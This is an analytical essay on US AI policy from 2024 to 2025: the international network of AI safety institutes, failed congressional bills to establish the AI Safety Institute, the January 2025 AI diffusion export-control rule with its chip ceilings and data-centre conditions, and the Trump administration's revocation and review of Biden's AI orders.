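The network of safety institutes was planned while Biden was still running for re-election, which suggests motives other than protecting a policy from one country's election, though a network of ten members looks like a good way to do that. In Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union stated their "shared ambition" to create such a network, in a text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024). The same day, the commerce secretary announced that a meeting would be held near San Francisco later that year (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul text but were not among the founding members in November, while Kenya joined without having signed.

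Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's director, explained the reasons for the network in July, in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Governments and companies spent far less on AI safety than on AI development, she said, so the institutes should avoid duplicating work and build on each other's strengths, such as Canadian research on reducing risks and Singapore's on detecting synthetic content. She also wanted countries to use compatible tests. Her interviewer, Gregory Allen, said that if Europe required a safety score of 10 and the United States required 5, companies could cope as long as both measured the score the same way. If the methods differed, he said, each company would need separate compliance staff for each market. The SQuAD 2.0 results showed that differing methods were a real problem.

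Kelly said her team favoured a "decentralized" and nimble network after asking the people running existing international organisations what had worked. A body without a headquarters or a treaty is also easier to continue when one member loses interest, but she expected the network to support American leadership, so it seems unlikely that the design was a plan for working without the United States.

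When the delegates met, they had good reason to consider that the United States might withdraw. Trump had left international agreements on climate and nuclear weapons in his first term. Haven (2024), in *Navigating Trump's AI Strategy*, advised the network to concentrate on catastrophic risks, which worried Trump's adviser Elon Musk, and to play down bias and fairness, which both men had criticised. She also suggested tiered membership, which would allow some contact with China without making it a full member.

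Officials in San Francisco mostly argued that the work should not divide the parties. *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) quotes Raimondo telling the audience that dangerous AI was in neither party's interest. Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, said in a recorded message that no country could deal with AI alone. Heather West of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, expected no reversal, or "180", in the institute's work.

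Foreign officials avoided speculating about how they would proceed without the United States. Asked whether it might pull out of the next AI summit, in Paris in February, the French minister Clara Chappaz said that everyone needed to take part and would be invited. Hong Yuen Poon, a senior Singaporean official, talked about countries helping one another, especially those with fewer resources.

The arrangements are better evidence than the speeches, and they suggest that officials were not preparing for an American exit. The United States held the chair, hosted the meeting and made the largest pledge for the first year. Officials worried about the next administration could have passed the chair to Britain, which had set up its own institute a year earlier. The Commerce Department kept the chair, although Trump had already won the election and the members had not yet settled the details of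 how the network would be governed.

Still, the network could continue without American leadership, because other members had their own staff and had already done much of the work. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, an account of a later test of AI agents, lists every founding member except the United States as a participant. When the members renamed the network in December 2025, the United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member. The network's loose design seems to have made it resilient, though there is little sign that Biden's officials chose the design for that purpose.

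### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Biden took up one AI question directly with China, outside the network. On 16 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Lima, he and President Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should control decisions to use nuclear weapons; Liang described this as renewing an existing commitment. The statement was a political promise, not a treaty, so neither country can legally hold the other to it, and in December 2026 it still depends entirely on whether the two governments choose to keep to it. In the United States, the companion framework of October 2024 separately barred agencies from removing people from these decisions, but it belonged to a memorandum that Trump replaced in June 2026.

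### The bills to establish the institute

Congress could have given the institute much stronger protection. The main Senate bill was the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act (S. 4178), which Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced with Young and others in April 2024. *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* lists three Republicans among the sponsors. The bill would have formally established the institute, directed it to develop standards and voluntary guidelines, and created facilities with the national laboratories for testing AI models.

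The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 31 July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). A voice vote doesn't record how many members were for or against, so it can understate opposition. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had opposed the bill and tried to amend it. Some of his amendments failed, but Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported that several passed. One directed the president to prohibit agencies from saying that AI systems should be designed equitably or that developers should check whether their systems disadvantage particular groups. Critics told IT Brew (2024) that Cruz was trying to undo protections in Biden's 2023 order.

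Because of the amendment, Democrats who wanted to put the institute into law would have had to either accept a ban on guidance that Biden's order had encouraged or remove the ban later and lose some Republican support.

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), which the House Science Committee had approved by October. The bill would have renamed the institute, which suggests that some Republicans objected more to the word "safety" than to the testing.

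Technology companies lobbied for the legislation, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Senate bill in the week of the committee vote. On 21 October, three days before Biden signed the national security memorandum, more than 60 organisations sent a joint letter to the leaders of both chambers. The trade group ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns on AI policy, organised the letter. The signatories asked Congress to authorise and fund the institute before the end of the year (ITI and ARI, 2024). They argued that other countries were setting up their own institutes and might write the rules for AI if the United States did not lead.

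The unusual mix of signatories included Amazon, Google and Anthropic, the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Palantir, the consumer group Public Knowledge, and organisations that campaign on catastrophic risks from AI. A permanent institute with no power to punish companies appealed to them as an alternative to a regulator. Campaigners wanted the government to keep the people and equipment it needed to test models, whatever rules it adopted later.

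ARI was open about wanting to protect the institute from Trump. Its spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, told TechCrunch, in a report reposted by Mesazona (2024), that a statute would guarantee the institute's existence "regardless of who's in the White House". His statement is the period's clearest evidence of an attempt to make an AI measure outlast Biden's presidency, but it comes from a campaign group. Biden's officials were less direct. *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, her prepared speech in San Francisco, praised companies for supporting the institute but did not ask Congress to pass either bill.

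MacKenzie also predicted that a president who repealed the 2023 order would dismantle the institute, which turned out to be too pessimistic. Revoking an order does not automatically close an office that an agency set up to carry it out, and the institute was still testing models a month after Trump revoked this one. A statute would have made the institute harder to close, but the institute would still have needed annual funding from Congress, and an administration could have shifted its priorities without abolishing it.

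### Objections

Cruz argued that the bill would make permanent the powers Biden had given NIST. MeriTalk quoted him as saying that it "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute". He accused wealthy AI entrepreneurs of exaggerating theoretical dangers to get the government to protect them from competition. He said China would gladly let Congress hold back American companies.

National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) made a similar argument, calling the companies' support for the bill a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that oversees it. It also attacked the institute's staff, particularly Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover that would leave most people dead.

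Supporters answered that the institute could not regulate anyone. Its tests and guidelines were voluntary. In Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described the institute as a potentially efficient way to provide technical services to the whole government. The companies asking for it to be made permanent included rivals of very different sizes.

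The disagreement was about whether voluntary standards would stay voluntary. IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* reports that Cruz later called standards a "code word for regulation", and he had a point. In July, Kelly had agreed with Allen that a bank might use the institute's guidance to decide which AI products to buy, which would put commercial pressure on developers to follow it. The European Union, another member of the network, could already write binding rules. In San Francisco, Raimondo said in one speech both that the institute was not a regulator and that nobody should release a system that the government could not certify as safe. A sceptical senator could easily have read the second remark as a plan to regulate.

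But the bill did not give the institute power to certify models or block their release. A future Congress would have had to pass another law to do that, with or without a permanent institute. Cruz's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about where standards might lead than as a description of the bill. The charge of capture has a similar weakness, because although large companies stood to gain from helping to write the guidelines, small ones were free to ignore them.

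### Why Congress passed nothing

The bill's supporters had little chance of getting separate floor votes in the few weeks left after the election, so they hoped to attach it to legislation that Congress had to pass, above all the annual defence policy bill. Obernolte said he was "very optimistic", according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, were working on a package of AI measures to add to the defence bill.

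Negotiators published the text of the defence bill on 7 December. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that the bill did not include the package. Franklin Square Group's *Tech Weekly* (2024) confirmed that it did not establish the institute by statute but did provide for an AI security centre inside the NSA. Congress was evidently willing to legislate on AI security within the defence agencies but left out the civilian testing body.

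A temporary spending bill was the last realistic chance to pass a statute for the institute. Axios' *Congress slips AI, China competition bills into CR* (2024) reported that the first version included measures on competition with China but not the AI bills their sponsors had fought for. Trump then backed a shorter version, which dropped even the limits on American investment in Chinese technology, according to Axios' *Tech measures are not in the new CR* (2024). The institute's supporters had therefore lost before the spending deal collapsed.

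Axios gave two explanations at the time. *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) blamed a few Republican senators, including Cruz, who had kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills. Axios also wrote that Senate Republicans had abandoned more than a year of work after the election because few of them wanted major legislation just before they took control.

The explanations are compatible. Cruz had objected since the summer, but his party was then in the minority and the committee approved the bill anyway. The election made him the committee's incoming chair, so he had no reason to compromise, and Republicans who liked the institute now had a reason to wait and write their own version. The Senate bill had also been moving slowly before the election. According to the tracker in The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), the committee had postponed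 its drafting session several times, and it did not formally send the bill to the full Senate until 18 December. The defence bill was finished by then.

Both bills expired with the old Congress on 3 January 2025. Young had promised to reintroduce his, under another name if necessary. But in February he was still waiting to learn what Trump wanted to do with the institute, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). Cruz now chaired the committee that would have to consider the bill.

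## January 2025: the AI diffusion rule and how it was meant to work

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department put into force a rule requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed AI models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. As an export control, it needed no vote in Congress. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggested that the rule might be the most ambitious use of technology policy as statecraft in modern history.

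Until then, BIS had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips away from China and other countries of concern. It introduced those controls in October 2022, and a year later it added more countries and began requiring licences for exports to any company with a Chinese parent company, wherever it operated. The new rule dealt with large numbers of chips going almost everywhere else.

BIS gave two main reasons for such broad controls. Press reports had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and stolen model weights could be copied instantly to anywhere in the world. BIS also wanted developers to build the largest training clusters in the United States or in countries where it saw little risk of theft or misuse. It accepted that foreign companies would find good uses for AI that American ones would miss, and that American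 developers might need data centres abroad. The rule therefore relied on ceilings, exemptions and conditions, with an outright ban only for countries that already faced one.

### Measuring chips and sorting countries

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by the length makes the figures comparable. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training large models, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

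The worldwide licence requirement applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance was high enough relative to their area. It also covered computers containing such chips, and chips made abroad with American technology. Chips that manufacturers neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, could still go to most of the world without a licence.

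BIS sorted countries into three groups:

- **The allied group** was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could generally keep buying chips without a licence if they signed a certificate promising not to pass them on.
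- **The embargoed group** was Macau and the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the full list. BIS left its existing near-ban on these countries as it was.
- **The middle group** was everyone else. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, pointed out that it included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen, as well as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were investing heavily in AI.

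BIS said it had chosen allies whose governments acted to stop chips being diverted and whose companies were likely to use AI in the common interest. It did not explain how it had applied these tests to each country. The list included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members and left out Singapore and Kenya, which had become founding members of the network of safety institutes two months earlier.

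BIS considered both where a buyer was located and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gave the example of Volvo, which most people think of as Swedish but which would count as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

### Ceilings for countries and for companies

Each middle-group country could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790,000,000 under ordinary licences from 2025 to the end of 2027. At 15,832 per chip, that is about 49,900 H100s (TrendForce quotes CSIS's figure of 49,901). BIS would presume in favour of approving applications below the ceiling and refuse those above it. Broken or resold chips no longer counted towards the ceiling. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same ceiling as Malta, with about half a million. Washington could raise a country's ceiling by up to 100 per cent if its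 government gave satisfactory promises about protecting chips.

Each buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP, or 1,699 H100s, per calendar year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the national ceiling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) set conditions to prevent abuse of this exemption. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and get a certificate that the buyer was within its limit. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a group could not claim a separate limit for each subsidiary. Exporters had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s.

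Buyers that wanted more could apply to become approved data-centre operators, known as validated end users. Approval came in two forms.

Companies from any country outside the embargoed group could apply for a **national** approval, which covered a single country. Each approved company had its own limit, which rose every quarter until 2027. The table converts BIS's figures into H100s.

| Period | Ceiling per company, per country (TPP) | H100s, rounded |
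|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
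| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These are running totals, so a company with 40,000 chips in the first quarter could add 20,000 in the second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated how large a cluster developers would need to train the most advanced models at each date, and set the figures about 12 months behind that. By 2027 a single approved company could own more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved companies in its country put together. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, and their chips did not count towards the national ceiling, as BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed. Only companies without approval had to share the 49,900, so no country faced a fixed limit on its total computing power.

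A **universal** approval was open only to companies based in the allied group, such as the large American cloud providers. This single authorisation let them build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group, but they could put no more than 25 per cent of their computing power in the middle group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

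The percentages favoured the largest cloud companies over smaller ones. A company owning the equivalent of a million H100s could place up to 250,000 in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in a single country such as Brazil. A company with 200,000 could place only 14,000 there. An operator needed about 713,000 for its 7 per cent allowance in one country to equal the ceiling for all of that country's unapproved buyers combined.

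### Following one order

Suppose a Polish-owned data-centre company in Poland wanted 10,000 H100s in late 2025 to train and run its own models. The order has a total processing performance (TPP) of 158,320,000. Poland was in the middle group, so the company could not use the exemption for allied companies. Another exemption, for companies that make or store chips, did not cover using them to train models.

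**The small-order exemption** would bring 1,699 chips that year. At that rate the company would need until 2030 to collect all 10,000.

**An ordinary licence** could cover the whole order. The company's supplier would have to show BIS a firm purchase order, and the licence would generally last one year instead of the usual four. The order would use just over 20 per cent of Poland's ceiling, so four orders of this size would fit under it and a fifth would exceed it by less than one per cent. Later buyers would have to wait for the Polish government to negotiate a higher ceiling.

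**National approval** would solve the problem of quantity by letting the company own 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. In return, the company would have to meet BIS's security conditions and open its records to inspection. It might also have to wait for a diplomatic agreement. BIS wrote in one part of the rule that it "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving a national operator, but in another that operators were eligible only if the two governments had an arrangement.

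Finally, a Polish company could **rent** time on chips that an American company with universal approval had installed in Poland. BIS put no new limit on renting computing power to run models, or on using models over the internet. But an approved operator could not let a Polish company train a model large enough to fall under the new control on model weights.

The country ceilings could keep unapproved buyers behind the leading American companies, but they could not by themselves stop those buyers from training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which BIS treated as the most dangerous. If one company bought all 49,900 chips allowed under the ordinary ceiling in the example and ran them at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, a plausible rate for large training runs, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months.

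### Conditions on approved data centres

Among other conditions, BIS required approved operators' data centres to follow FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services holding unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators needed round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and they had to vet anyone who could enter unescorted.

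Model weights had to be kept on machines that no other organisation used. Operators had to work out how fast data needed to leave through each connection and block anything faster. If someone could still copy out the weights within six months at the permitted rate, the operator had to replace open access with an interface that allowed only specific tasks, such as sending questions to the model.

Twice a year, operators had to report where all their chips were. Applicants for national approval had to explain how they could prove that chips had stayed in the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and trusted servers nearby, since the signals would take longer if a chip had been moved far away.

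Other conditions concerned China. To be approved to receive large numbers of American chips, an operator could have no ties to certain foreign military or intelligence bodies, and it had to report investors from embargoed countries above a low threshold. It also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from companies based in China.

### The control on model weights

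BIS also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the threshold Biden had used in his 2023 order. It would presume against approving exports outside the allied group. Companies based in an allied country could hold such weights in allied or middle-group countries without a licence, but in middle-group countries they had to store them in a facility that met the main security conditions. The control extended to models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US controls.

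Developers who published their weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open model above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models no more capable than the best open one, because nobody would have reason to steal them when a model at least as good was freely available. The control would therefore loosen whenever anyone, including a Chinese developer, published a better open model. Developers could ask the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department for a technical opinion on which closed models qualified.

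This part of the rule gave the institute a role in export control, although its supporters in Congress had presented it as a purely voluntary body. The institute's view of a model could determine whether the developer needed a licence, though the institute could not grant or refuse one.

### The timetable and two ways to read it

According to a notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Office of the Federal Register made the text available on 10 January. The rule took effect on 13 January and appeared in print on 15 January. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, which was also the deadline for public comments. Security duties on data-centre protection, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting were due on 15 January 2026. The exemptions and approvals were available at once so that companies could use them before the restrictions applied.

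On one reading, Biden's officials were handing their successors a finished policy with time to adjust it. The new administration would have 115 days from Trump's inauguration to the compliance date. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told reporters she expected the next administration might make changes in response to the comments. The Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) cited news reports in which Biden officials said they had consulted Trump's team about the rule. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), Gibson Dunn expected the aims behind the rule to continue to motivate Trump's officials.

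Trump's team could also have made the officials' public arguments. Raimondo said that the United States led the world in AI and that "it's critical that we keep it that way". Sullivan argued that the rule would keep the most advanced AI in the United States and among close allies, and prevent the industry from moving abroad as battery and renewable-energy manufacturing had. In his farewell address on 15 January, the day the rule was printed, Biden said that America, "not China", must lead the world in developing AI.

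On the other reading, the outgoing officials were forcing the new administration to act. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called its summary of the rule *The Parting Blow*. The rule was already law when Trump took office, and it would bind companies in May unless someone acted. His officials would have to decide what to do about a long and technical regulation while the administration was still filling posts. If they withdrew it, opponents could accuse them of being soft on China. Companies could not wait for a decision either. Gibson Dunn advised its clients in January to start preparing immediately, and BIS was counting licences granted since 1 January towards the country ceilings.

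The rule's origins suggest that it was a considered policy rather than a last-minute manoeuvre. BIS began work well before the election and spent about a year studying the question with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) described the result as "long-awaited". BIS had also issued earlier chip controls as interim final rules. A Harris administration would probably have issued something similar.

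Biden's officials could still have left the draft unpublished for the next administration. By putting it into force, they ensured that their policy would stand unless the new administration acted. But they did little to make it hard to remove. No company had to comply with the restrictions before the inauguration, and BIS can withdraw an export control without the usual notice. Two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

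### The objections

Oracle attacked the plan before it was public. In a blog post of 5 January, its executive vice-president Ken Glueck predicted that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry, shrinking the world market for American chip companies by 80 per cent and handing the lost share to China. That figure is hard to believe, since the United States and its 18 partners, where most of the largest buyers were based, were nearly exempt. But Oracle had a particular reason to worry, because it was planning large data centres in Malaysia, a middle-group country where the rule would let it place only 7 per cent of its computing power.

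In Nvidia's response on 13 January, Ned Finkle, who ran its government relations, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had "drafted in secret". He praised Trump's first term, which suggests he was writing mainly for the incoming administration. He also complained that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. This was misleading, because BIS had exempted most exports of gaming chips.

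John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objected that the government was rushing out a major change days before a handover and without meaningful input from industry. He was largely right about the lack of input. BIS listed the government departments it had worked with on the rule, but no companies. The law did not require BIS to consult anyone outside government first, but a rule that set ceilings for well over a hundred countries would have benefited from such consultation. BIS instead asked for comments on a rule already in force, and the Federal Register (2025) had logged 67 by mid-May.

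Governments in the middle group objected to their ranking. Two members of the European Commission, Maroš Šefčovič and Henna Virkkunen, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule also restricted trade within the EU's single market. A German company that bought chips under the allied exemption had to promise not to transfer them to a company in Poland or Portugal without American permission.

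Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* focused on the percentage limits. It argued that the 25 per cent limit would greatly reduce the market for American chips. It also argued that each cloud company would use its full 7 per cent in each of three large countries, such as India and Brazil, and that smaller countries would then have trouble attracting providers. The argument about smaller countries is stronger. The 25 per cent limit applied to where cloud companies put their own chips, and Nvidia could still sell to national operators and under ordinary licences. But a small country with no strong company of its own would have depended on foreign cloud providers that had little reason to use their quota there.

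In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to drop the rule's numerical limits on the middle group of countries but keep its security standards. In April, seven Republican senators asked the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw the whole rule, warning that it would drive buyers towards cheap Chinese substitutes.

### The defences

Anthropic was the most prominent company to support the rule. In a submission published on 30 April, it argued that access to computing power was one of America's main advantages over China and that smugglers were eroding that advantage. It proposed three changes: letting middle-group countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements with Washington, lowering the limit on small orders, and giving BIS more money for enforcement. Nvidia mocked the submission for its stories of smugglers hiding chips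 in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters.

Anthropic's worry about small orders was reasonable, because the rule limited how much each buyer could receive but not the number of buyers. Thirty front companies, each ordering 1,699 H100s, could obtain almost 51,000, more than the whole country's ceiling. The certificates and advance notices would give BIS records of these orders, but it would need enough staff to check whether the buyers were genuine.

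Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It competed with developers abroad and rented most of its computing power from American cloud companies, so ceilings on foreign buyers would do it little harm. A week before the rule came out, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that Trump should tighten chip controls and close loopholes. His co-author, Matt Pottinger, a China specialist who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had no obvious commercial stake. Pottinger's support shows that Democrats were not alone in wanting stricter controls, although he and Amodei were defending the general approach, not the particular ceilings BIS chose.

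On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning. Opponents took it as proof that export controls had failed, while Amodei replied that controls would matter more as developers needed ever more chips. Neither conclusion follows from one model. DeepSeek had trained on chips that it could buy before BIS tightened its controls in October 2023, so R1 could not show how well the later controls worked, let alone the diffusion rule, which nobody yet had to follow.

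### Would buyers have turned to Chinese chips?

The senators, Oracle and other opponents relied on the claim that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones. There is some logic to this, because a company refused a licence still needs computing power, and once it has built its software around Huawei's chips it may not switch back. BIS's conditions would have made the choice between American and Chinese chips starker, because operators had to give up Chinese AI chips to gain approval.

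Chinese companies had few AI chips to sell abroad in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, whom Trump appointed to run BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Four countries could have bought about that many chips under their ordinary ceilings, and each Huawei chip was less powerful than an H100. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project using up to 3,000 Huawei chips but later retracted the statement. The ceilings were also probably too high to create a shortage in most countries during the first year.

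The claim that the limits would push buyers toward Chinese chips is stronger for later years. TrendForce reported CSIS's warning that the limits might in effect shrink as hardware improved. The TPP ceiling would still allow the same amount of computing power, but in fewer, faster chips, and that amount would fall further behind what leading developers were using. If Chinese production had grown by 2027, an unapproved buyer would have had more reason to consider Chinese chips and more of them to choose from. BIS had planned to review the ceilings every year, but only for the years after 2027. Because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody can say how many buyers would have switched.

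### Do controls on China alone leak?

Defenders of the rule claimed that controls aimed only at China could not work because its companies would get chips through other countries, and there is evidence that they did. CSIS wrote that chips were increasingly reaching China through third countries. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. In June, the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, nearly three times a country's ceiling under the rule. The range is very wide, as expected for an illegal trade, but even 10,000 chips are enough to train a large model.

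Smuggling is a good reason to require licences, reporting and inspections in the countries that chips pass through, but a weaker reason to impose ceilings. A licence already lets BIS check who is buying and where the chips will go, and a genuine Polish hospital or bank is no more likely to smuggle chips once its country reaches the ceiling of 49,900. A ceiling also would not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in another country, which requires no smuggling. BIS restricted such rentals only for training models above the 10²⁶ threshold.

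The ceilings make more sense as a way to control where companies built the largest data centres. Without them, the governments of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could have used cheap energy and public money to attract clusters as large as those in the United States, without any smuggling. Any danger to American security depended on how far Washington could trust those governments over many years, and Biden's officials wanted a default limit while they found out. Raimondo did not expect export controls to decide the contest with China. In December 2024 she told *The Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that American investment mattered more.

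## January to April 2025: what the new administration revoked, reviewed and left alone

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Executive Order 14110), as he had promised in Iowa 13 months earlier. Over the next hundred days, his officials reviewed the other AI measures they had inherited. Almost everything they cancelled or rewrote came from the 2023 order, and most of the measures from Biden's last three months stayed in force.

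### The revocation

Trump revoked Order 14110, on AI, along with 77 of Biden's other orders and memoranda in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), where it was 59th on the list. In the introduction, he attacked diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gave no reason for revoking the AI order.

The list of revoked orders omitted Biden's January orders on data centres and cybersecurity but included one about former AmeriCorps volunteers, which he had signed on 16 January, the same day as the cybersecurity order. Trump's staff had evidently checked the orders from Biden's last week, so they probably left the two technology orders alone on purpose.

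The revocation ended agencies' duty to carry out the remaining tasks under Order 14110. Trump told the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had already done under the 78 cancelled documents. He also gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda. The White House published the second list, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, on 14 March. It cancelled memoranda on the national security workforce and on arms sales but left NSM-25 in place.

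Biden had also used Order 14110 to amend a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious hacking. In March the White House told Congress that the emergency itself remained in effect.

### The reporting rule that BIS never finished

The part of Order 14110 that bound private companies required developers of very large models to report to the government. This requirement lost its presidential mandate on 20 January 2025. BIS had collected one round of reports through a compulsory survey, which it sent out on 26 January 2024. On 11 September 2024, it published a proposed rule for a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

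Under the proposal, a company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The same would have applied to anyone acquiring a computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,500 H100s at their 8-bit speed. BIS would then send questions on at least the subjects listed in Order 14110, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

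BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them large, and to require a total of 5,000 hours of work a year from them. All or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold, so the rule would have produced little information at first. It would have become useful later, by giving the government notice of the largest training runs before they began.

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the reports would help ensure that models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for adversaries to misuse. But the legal basis for the proposal was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information to study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS therefore argued that makers of military aircraft, satellites and security software increasingly relied on AI, and that the government needed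 to know whether the most capable models would be available and safe for them to use. This argument is weaker for a model sold mainly as an office assistant than for one that guides missiles.

The rule was only a proposal and bound nobody, so Trump's officials had nothing to repeal. The Commerce Department had no instruction to collect the same information, but it still had the power to do so, because the Defense Production Act still applied and a 2012 order had already given the department the act's information-gathering powers.

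BIS did not finish its short reporting rule in the 101 days between the end of the comment period and the inauguration, although it published the far longer diffusion rule in that time. If Biden's officials had mainly wanted to constrain their successors, they would have had good reason to finish both. A final reporting rule would have stayed in effect after the revocation until someone removed it, though the new Congress could have cancelled it by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act.

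### Executive Order 14179

On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He wrote in the opening paragraph that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but he had already done the revoking three days earlier, and the sections that follow only order reviews, revisions and a new plan.

The order required Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency and his national security adviser to review all actions that agencies had taken under Order 14110. They had to identify any that did or might conflict with a new national policy or hinder it. The policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to benefit the economy, national security and people's well-being. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law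 allowed. If that would take time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

"Dominance" is a vague standard. An official could call a testing requirement an obstacle because it delays products, or a help because customers trust tested products. Trump gave no criteria for choosing between these views, and an action could go on the list even if it only might be inconsistent with the policy.

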